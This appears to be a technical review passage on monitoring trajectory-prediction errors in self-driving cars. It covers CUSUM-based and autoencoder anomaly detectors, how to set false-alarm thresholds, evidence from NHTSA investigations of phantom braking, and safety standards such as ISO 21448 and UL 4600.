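Guo and Su found that the errors of the same two networks, GRIP++ and FQA, fall into a low mode and a high mode. The high mode contains from 6% of errors (GRIP++ on motorways) to 42% (FQA on ApolloScape). On motorways, errors stay low for long periods and rise at lane changes and merges, whereas at city junctions the mode changes often. Neither the number of nearby road users nor their speeds indicates when the mode switches. The modes also depend on the network. On the same motorway recordings, 19% of FQA's errors are in the high mode, compared with 6% of GRIP++'s.

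Their mode-aware CUSUM does three things at each step:

1. It decides which mode the current error fits better, taking into account how common each mode is.
2. It updates a threshold for that mode from the spread σ of the mode's last 50 errors. The basic threshold is (2/d²) × ln((1 − β)/α), where d is σ times a fixed multiplier and α and β are the target rates of false alarms and misses. The new threshold moves a tenth of the way towards this value.
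3. It adds the evidence to a separate sum for that mode, comparing the abnormal distribution with the normal distribution of that mode alone.

They tested it on simulated error sequences that switched between modes in four ways, with 5,000 runs for each.

| How the mode changes | Delay, ordinary CUSUM (steps) | Delay, mode-aware (steps) | Mean time to false alarm, ordinary (steps) | Mean time to false alarm, mode-aware (steps) |
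|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| No fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| At random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

The mode-aware detector is faster and has fewer false alarms in every row. The gains are large when modes persist or change without a pattern, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. On the forecast errors of GRIP++, the mode-aware detector raised AUROC from 87% to 93% and AUPRC from 5.3% to 11.1%.

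The false-alarm figures are far from what a car needs. At ten steps a second, 3,000 steps between false alarms is only five minutes. Another test gives a false alarm rate of about 3.5%, with delays of 8.2 steps when the abnormal distribution is known and 12.4 when it is not. By the paper's definition, 3.5% means a false alarm every 29 steps, which doesn't match the thousands of steps in the table, so the test must have used a different setting or measure. Either way, these results are not enough to infer the delay at one false alarm per 100 hours.

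### Tracking how errors change from step to step

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, a follow-up by the same researchers, models the switching between modes. It estimates the chance of a mode change at each step as 0.15 for cars following each other on a motorway, 0.50 at junctions with traffic lights and 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians. With a switching chance of p, a mode lasts 1/p steps on average, which is nearly seven steps on the motorway and about 1.1 in crowded areas. The crowded-area figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the high mode as lasting several steps. In those areas, the second mode may mostly describe noisy errors.

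The new detector uses pairs of successive errors instead of single errors. It measures how far the pairs in each block of 50 are from those in normal driving, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. It then subtracts an offset from each distance and adds up the results as CUSUM does. It can therefore respond to a change in how often errors switch between low and high, even if each error is ordinary. At comparable mean times to false alarm, it cut delays by 15% to 35%. Its false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 24% on motorways and 39% on ApolloScape, compared with 36% and 51% for the mode-aware CUSUM.

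The results have two technical problems. The paper reports an average worst-case delay of 17.5 steps, but a detector that checks only at the end of each block of 50 errors cannot respond that quickly in the worst case. The researchers may have used a sliding window, which the paper mentions when discussing computation. They also set the offset to the average distance between normal blocks and the reference, so the sum has no tendency to fall in normal driving. It therefore reaches any threshold much sooner than the exponential guarantee suggests, and a higher offset would be safer.

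### From forecast errors to reconstruction errors

All three of these papers monitor prediction error, but CUSUM needs only one number per step, so an autoencoder's reconstruction error can take its place. That would remove the wait for a forecast period to end. The evidence formula should suit the distribution of the errors, however. If normal errors follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape α, and abnormal errors are r times as large on average, each error adds

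α × ((1 − 1/r) × e/μ − ln r)

to the sum. For SelfOracle's α of 15 and a doubling of the error (r = 2), every error more than 39% above the normal mean raises the sum. Abnormal errors add 4.6 per step on average, which would pass a threshold of 15 in about four steps if the errors were independent.

The main obstacle is that successive errors are not independent. With 16-position windows that start one step apart, one tracking glitch raises up to 16 successive errors. Four flagged windows in a row are then hardly stronger evidence than one, and the eᵇ guarantee no longer holds. Scoring only every sixteenth window would remove the overlap, but the eight updates in the worked example would then take 13 seconds instead of 0.8. It is probably better to keep the overlapping windows and calibrate the threshold on whole drives, using each drive's highest CUSUM sum as its score. The threshold would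 then be higher than 15, but how much higher would have to be measured on real trajectories.

The closest experiment with reconstruction error uses computer-network traffic, not road traffic. In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) take each error's squared distance from the normal mean, subtract the normal variance and a fixed allowance, and add up the results over time. They set the threshold from normal data and a required mean time to false alarm, without any information about anomalies. For the network experiment, they used an autoencoder with a related test that classifies a whole sequence as normal or an attack. It recognised attacks after six steps on average, with 0.4% missed and 0.8% false alarms. An autoencoder with errors averaged over a fixed window needed at least 20 steps for the same accuracy.

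They also clip each error at the 95th percentile of normal errors, which limits how much an isolated spike can add to the sum. In the worked example, a single glitch with an error of 5.5 would add 16 to the ordinary CUSUM and cause an alarm by itself. With errors clipped at 2.5, no step could add more than 4, so an alarm would need at least four high errors.

Engineers can't copy their settings directly. The allowance is 0.4 times the clipping level, which in the worked example is 0.4 × 1.82 = 0.73. The largest contribution from a high error is (1.82 − 1)² − 0.25 = 0.42, which is less than the allowance, so the sum would never grow, however abnormal the driving. An engineer has to choose an allowance that suits the scale of the squared errors.

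Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos also acknowledge that their method cannot detect anomalies that lower the error. Accumulating errors over time therefore doesn't help detect a stationary car or a wrong-way driver at a steady speed.

### Separate thresholds for each context

A detector can also allow for difficult traffic by using a separate threshold for each road type or manoeuvre. In the earlier mixture of steady driving and turns, the single threshold for 1% false alarms was 0.148, while separate thresholds for the same rate are 0.072 for steady driving and 0.215 for turns. With separate thresholds, the detector flags a car driving steadily with an error of 0.10, which the single threshold misses, but it misses anomalous turns with errors between 0.148 and 0.215.

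Using separate thresholds for different conditions can substantially change which tracks a detector flags. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* compares a single threshold for fishing vessels with a separate one for each combination of fishing method and reported status, such as "at anchor" or "under way using engine". The separate thresholds were 25% and 36% lower for two groups that mostly sail in straight lines, and 25% higher for a group that drifts with the current. The single threshold flagged 234 tracks and the separate thresholds flagged 292, but both flagged only 156 of the same tracks. The tracks were not labelled, so the comparison does not show which approach is more accurate.

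Training a separate autoencoder for each context changed the results again. The 160 tracks that only these autoencoders flagged exceeded their thresholds by an average of 71%, compared with 5% for the 62 that only the shared autoencoder flagged. The paper takes this as a sign that separate autoencoders find clearer anomalies. The difference may also mean that an autoencoder trained on less data reconstructs unfamiliar but legitimate tracks badly.

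Every context needs its own calibration set, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 errors from roundabouts, another 9,999 from motorway merges, and so on. The fishing study dropped combinations with too few tracks, but a car cannot drop rare kinds of junction because it still has to drive through them.

The context should also come from a source that the anomaly can't change. A vessel that reports a false status gets the threshold for that status. Similarly, a detector that chooses the threshold by recognising the manoeuvre may mistake a swerve for the start of a turn and apply a more lenient threshold. A map gives the road type regardless of how the agent behaves.

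### When the threshold adapts to the anomaly

A threshold that follows recent errors can adapt to an anomaly and stop detecting it. The z-score that Guo and colleagues tested has this weakness because its moving average and standard deviation include the newest errors. Suppose the window holds ten errors and noise is negligible. The first abnormal error has a z-score of 3, however large it is, so a detector that requires more than 3 never raises an alarm. The z-score then falls to 2 at the second abnormal error, 1 at the fifth and zero at the tenth, when the window contains only abnormal errors. This may explain part of the z-score's long delay in their tests.

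CUSUM has the same problem if its estimate of the normal mean adapts too quickly. In the worked example, if the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new error, the sum grows by 2, 1.6, 1.2 and so on after abnormal driving starts. It peaks at 6.9 after seven steps and then shrinks, so on average it stays well below the threshold of 15. If the estimate moves only a hundredth of the way, the alarm comes after nine steps, almost as early as without adaptation.

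Another weakness of the mode-aware detector is that it infers the mode from the current error alone. Suppose the normal high mode also has a mean error of 2. The detector assigns most abnormal errors of about 2 to the high mode, and if it is set to detect a rise of 1 above that mode, these errors lower the sum by 2 per step on average. A driver whose errors stay at 2 for a minute on an empty motorway may therefore never trigger an alarm, even though such a long spell would be extremely unusual where errors are high only 6% of the time. The detector based on pairs of errors suits this case better because the pairs change when the mode stops switching.

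Some simple precautions reduce the risk. The detector can stop adapting while its sum is above a low warning level, or estimate the normal level only from errors that are several seconds old. The threshold can also have a fixed upper limit, calibrated on the most difficult normal traffic. None of these measures can distinguish an abnormal driver from a difficult junction when both produce the same errors for the same length of time.

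## How many false alarms and misses are acceptable on the road?

There is no agreed number, because it depends on what the car does when the alarm goes off. Several false alarms an hour are acceptable if the car only saves a recording, but very few are acceptable if it brakes hard, since cyclists and motorcyclists have ridden into the back of robotaxis that braked without good reason. An engineer can calculate a tolerable rate from how serious a false alarm is, how serious a miss is and how often real anomalies occur, but the last two are mostly guesswork.

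### From a percentage to alarms per hour

A car that tracks 20 agents and scores each one ten times a second makes 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 720,000 decisions an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 7,200 normal windows an hour, or two every second.

False flags come in runs, so there are fewer separate alarms than flagged windows. Each window covers 16 positions and overlaps its neighbours, so one bad position from the tracker appears in 16 successive windows. If every false flag belonged to a run of 16, the 7,200 flagged windows would make 450 alarms, or one every eight seconds. Real runs vary in length. A small glitch may push only a few of its 16 windows over the threshold, while a slow three-point turn can keep the error high for ten seconds.

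Alarms merge further when the car is already responding to one. Stocco and colleagues ignored SelfOracle's repeated false alarms because they assumed that the first one immediately starts a recovery procedure. If the procedure takes ten seconds and false alarms arrive at random, every eight seconds on average, the car starts a procedure every 18 seconds on average, or 200 times an hour. That is fewer than half of the 450 alarms, but the car spends 33 minutes of every hour responding to false alarms. For a monitor like this, the share of driving time spent responding is a better measure than the number of alarms.

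A target of one false alarm per 100 hours is far stricter than a 1% false-alarm rate per window. If each false alarm is a run of 16 windows, the detector may flag only 16 of the 72 million normal windows in that time, or one in 4.5 million. Few engineers have enough recordings to set a per-window percentile that high, which is another reason to calibrate on whole drives.

At the same threshold, alarms also increase with the number of agents, because the detector makes a decision about each one. A junction with 50 agents requires 25 times as many decisions per second as a country road with two. The car can reduce false alarms by scoring only the agents that could reach its path in the next few seconds. Scoring four agents out of 20, for example, removes about 80% of them. This risks missing an anomaly, because the car has to forecast which agents could reach its path, and the forecast is most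 likely to be wrong for an agent behaving abnormally.

### What an alarm means when anomalies are rare

The best autoencoder on the 2022 urban benchmark caught 95% of abnormal steps only by flagging 76% of normal ones. With about 20% of the steps abnormal, precision at that setting is

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.8) = 24%.

If one step in a thousand is abnormal, the same calculation gives about 0.1%.

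An alarm multiplies the odds that an agent is behaving abnormally by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95/0.76 = 1.25. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1.25 to 4, and odds of 1 to 999 become 1.25 to 999, so the alarm adds almost no information in either case. If one step in a thousand is abnormal, the ratio must be about 1,000 for half of all alarms to be right. A 50% detection rate with a 0.05% false-alarm rate would achieve this.

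Nobody has measured the true base rate. The benchmark's 80 abnormal scenes contain 1,412 abnormal steps, or about 1.8 seconds per scene. If anomalies on real roads last as long, a base rate of one abnormal step in 1,000 means about 41 anomalies an hour among the 20 agents, and one in 10,000 means about four. Four an hour seems closer to ordinary driving, though that depends on how odd a manoeuvre has to be to count as an anomaly.

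### The cost rule

Precision alone can't settle where the threshold belongs, because a false alarm and a miss do different amounts of harm. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Let b be the base rate, and let f(s) and g(s) be the densities of a score s in normal and abnormal driving, which CUSUM also compares. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a window with score s is abnormal are

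(b / (1 − b)) × (g(s) / f(s)).

If the detector raises an alarm, it pays C_F when the window is normal. If it stays silent, it pays C_M when the window is abnormal. An alarm is the cheaper choice when C_M times the chance of an anomaly exceeds C_F times the chance of normal driving, which is the same as

g(s) / f(s) > C_F(1 − b) / (C_M·b).

With a base rate of one in 10,000 and a miss weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.9999/0.1, or about 10. The detector should raise an alarm when the score is more than ten times as likely in abnormal as in normal driving.

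At that threshold, the chance that the window is abnormal is only one in 1,001. An engineer who weighs misses and false alarms this way would accept up to 1,000 false alarms for one detection, so a precision far below 1% is not a problem in itself.

The rule also shows when a monitor is worse than none. Suppose one window in 10,000 is abnormal and missing it is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Having no monitor is then as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The benchmark autoencoder at its 95% setting would raise about 7,600 false alarms and still miss 5% of the anomalies, which together are as bad as about 7,650 false alarms. A much higher threshold would do better than no monitor, but possibly not by much. The table assumes that normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and places the threshold where the ratio is 10.

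| AUROC (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Detection rate (%) | Cost saved compared with no monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 36 | 21 |
| 95 | 1.6 | 57 | 41 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 83 | 73 |

Under these assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 77%, about what the best autoencoder reached on the benchmark, is of little use. Real scores have longer tails than bell curves, so a few extreme anomalies may be easier to catch than the first row shows.

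The false-alarm rates in the table also cast doubt on the assumed costs. At 720,000 decisions an hour, a rate of 1.6% flags more than 11,000 windows every hour. A car that braked for even a tenth of them would be unusable, so a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 cannot be right for a monitor that triggers braking. It might suit one that only makes the car slightly more cautious.

The engineer knows f from normal recordings but does not know g or b. If b is one in 100,000, the factor in the example rises from 10 to 100, and if b is one in 1,000, it falls to 1. Uncertainty about g matters just as much. Suppose the engineer sets a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the scores again follow bell curves. If abnormal scores average one standard deviation above normal ones, the detector misses 98% of them. At three standard deviations it misses 54%, and at five it misses 3%. The normal recordings are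 the same in all three cases, so a threshold set from them determines the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

### What needless braking has done

The harm from false alarms is easier to study, because cars already brake for things that aren't there. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has investigated several cases. None involved an autoencoder, but the cars braked unnecessarily, as a car would if its monitor raised false alarms.

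| Vehicles | Number | Reports or events | Crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 incidents | 0 | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47, possibly related | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 reports | 3, as alleged by owners | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
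| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | Closed August 2024 after a recall |
| Zoox robotaxis and test cars | 258 | 4 collisions | 4 | Closed March 2025 after a recall |

The largest case was also the mildest. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), Tesla drivers using cruise control or Autopilot typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers had filed 314 complaints by February 2022, when the investigation began, but only 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. Some of the early complaints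 coincided with news coverage, so publicity affected the counts as well as braking.

Hondas with automatic emergency braking have a worse record. NHTSA linked 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes to possible false braking in the CR-V and Accord. It has since opened an engineering analysis of the Insight and Passport (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025), the step it must take before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). Honda says some customers may have misunderstood the system's limits, while many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal. Both investigations appear to be still open.

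The robotaxi cases come closest to trajectory monitoring, because bad forecasts of other road users caused some of the braking. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts ten crashes that Cruise's cars contributed to, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise says that its software could brake unexpectedly when it mispredicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist approaching from behind. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

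NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that all four Zoox collisions involved vulnerable road users and three caused injuries. Zoox's recall papers describe one in San Francisco, in which a motorcycle riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind the car and crossed from the left to the right of its lane. The software wrongly expected a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. Zoox argued that such situations were unlikely and of low severity. A detector trained on ordinary traffic might well flag that rider, and if its alarm triggered the brakes, the result would be the same.

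These counts allow a rough check on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a needless brake. Cruise's cars had ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or one in 763. The braking was probably justified in many of these events, because NHTSA selected them by deceleration and similar limits, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. If all ten crashes followed needless braking, the chance of a crash per needless brake was at least one in 763. A cost ratio of 1,000 would then require the average miss to do more harm than one such crash. If instead one missed anomaly in ten ends in a crash of similar severity, the ratio is at most 76, and with a base rate of one in 10,000 the factor in the cost rule rises from 10 to at least 130.

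Tesla's figures suggest the opposite. With no crashes in 25,900 incidents, the rule of three puts the chance of a crash below about one in 8,600. On the same assumption about misses, a miss is at least 860 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the factor is below 12. Two differences between these cars and driverless cars in cities could explain the gap. Tesla drivers cut the braking short themselves, and most were on fast roads, where a cyclist is unlikely to be close behind.

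### For and against frequent alarms

One argument for favouring detection is that a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. Wiederer and colleagues consider a miss worse, and give the example that overlooking a driver distracted by texting may be fatal. Stocco and colleagues likewise contrast a possible fatal crash with the discomfort caused by false alarms. Tesla's record partly supports them, since thousands of drivers had an unpleasant moment and nobody crashed. False alarms are also easier to correct. Each one leaves a recording of nothing happening, which engineers can use to improve the detector, while a miss may stay unknown until someone gets hurt. It is therefore easier for a carmaker to start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence accumulates than to start with a high one, because it may never collect the evidence for lowering it.

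The case against frequent alarms is that a false alarm can cause injury as well as discomfort once it moves the car. The people injured in the Cruise and Zoox crashes included riders outside the vehicle, who had no say in how cautious it should be. When dangerous road users are rare, the car will also brake far more often for ordinary ones. If the alarm goes to a person, that person will probably stop paying attention after many false alarms, and the real detection rate will then fall below the measured one. Misses may also be less harmful than they seem, because the car's planner and emergency braking still react to a wrong-way driver whom the monitor overlooks. A miss does harm only when they fail too. A weak detector with a low threshold therefore adds a definite risk for a small and uncertain benefit.

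Both arguments are sound, and which one is stronger depends mostly on how the car responds to an alarm. The first is convincing if the car just becomes a little more careful, and the second if it stops in traffic.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Saving a scene for later study has almost no effect on the road, so the number of acceptable alarms depends on how much time people have to review them. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives 10,000 hours a day. One reviewer who spends a minute on each scene can watch about 400 a day, which allows about one alarm per 25 hours of driving.

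Keeping more distance from an odd driver delays the car by a few seconds and may let another car cut into the gap. The car can start doing this early, before the evidence is strong, and can return to its normal distance without anyone noticing much.

If each remote-help call takes an operator two minutes and 1,000 cars each raise one alarm an hour, about 33 operators have to work without a break. At one alarm per car every 100 hours, one operator is busy for 20 minutes of each hour. Remote help is too slow to deal with a car that is swerving now, but it suits a blocked road or a person directing traffic by hand.

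Stopping is the most disruptive response to an alarm. NHTSA found that none of the Cruise immobilisations it reviewed had caused a crash or injury, but that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether others could see it. Pulling over on a quiet street is much safer than stopping in a motorway lane.

Each response needs its own threshold because some responses do more harm than others when they are needless. Suppose a needless hard brake does 1 unit of harm, an undetected anomaly does 1,000, and one in 10,000 trajectories is anomalous. If braking averts all the harm from an anomaly and is the only response available, the car should brake when g/f exceeds 10. Now add a milder response, keeping more distance, which does 0.1 units of harm when needless and averts a third of the harm from an anomaly. It is worthwhile when 333 times the odds of an anomaly exceeds 0.1, which happens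 when g/f is above 3. Braking is then worthwhile only when g/f is above 13.5, instead of 10, because it does 0.9 more units of harm than the milder response when needless and averts only the remaining 667 units.

An engineer who has only normal data can't compute these ratios but can still choose two false-alarm rates. The lower threshold might allow one false alarm an hour, and the upper threshold might allow one every 1,000 hours. DeepGuard's error bands are similar, but they rely on known simulated crashes.

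Two thresholds also prevent an alarm from flickering. If successive errors are 0.066, 0.064, 0.067 and 0.063, a monitor with a single threshold of 0.065 raises two alarms in under half a second. If the alarm instead starts above 0.065 and ends only when the error falls below 0.055, the monitor raises one. But false alarms then last longer, so this works better when an alarm makes the car keep extra distance than when it makes the car brake.

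### What the safety standards require

An autoencoder that raises a false alarm is still working as it was trained to. Older safety engineering concentrated on faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning poor specification or performance. Needless braking and missed anomalies are both hazards of this kind.

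The 2019 version of the document (ISO, 2019) already included an annex with a worked example of how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes the general procedure. The carmaker first sets an acceptance criterion, the residual risk it will accept from a hazardous scenario, and then a validation target, the number of test hours or representative miles needed to show that the car meets that criterion. For a monitor, a criterion of one needless brake per 10,000 hours would require, by the rule of three, 30,000 test hours without a needless brake.

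ISO (2022) lists measures for a car that fails its criterion, including modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority. These correspond closely to the graded responses, since a monitor that slows the car restricts a function and one that calls the driver hands over authority. The document also has a chapter on observing cars in operation and resolving any problems.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and would cover an autoencoder used as a safety monitor. It addresses undesired safety-related behaviour caused by, among other things, insufficient outputs of the AI (ISO, 2024). A draft from August 2024 includes a clause on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", so the carmaker has to document and defend the threshold as a design decision.

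UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Its publisher, UL, states that the standard sets no performance criteria and no pass or fail limits for safety. A company could therefore justify a monitor with one false alarm an hour or one in 1,000 hours, if its argument for that rate is sound.

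The standard does require the company to keep checking that argument after launch. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which connect the safety case to operating data and can reveal that a planned protection isn't working. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often one sensor channel fails to detect pedestrians, from lagging ones, such as the number of collisions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also treats detecting unfamiliar data as part of safety work throughout a system's life.

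For a trajectory monitor, alarms per hour in each city would be a leading indicator. To find misses, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for collisions, emergency stops and sudden evasive steering, and count how many happened without an earlier alarm about the agent involved. This count doesn't give the full miss rate because it leaves out anomalies that led to none of these events. But it covers the misses that mattered most, and the search also provides labelled examples that normal recordings cannot.
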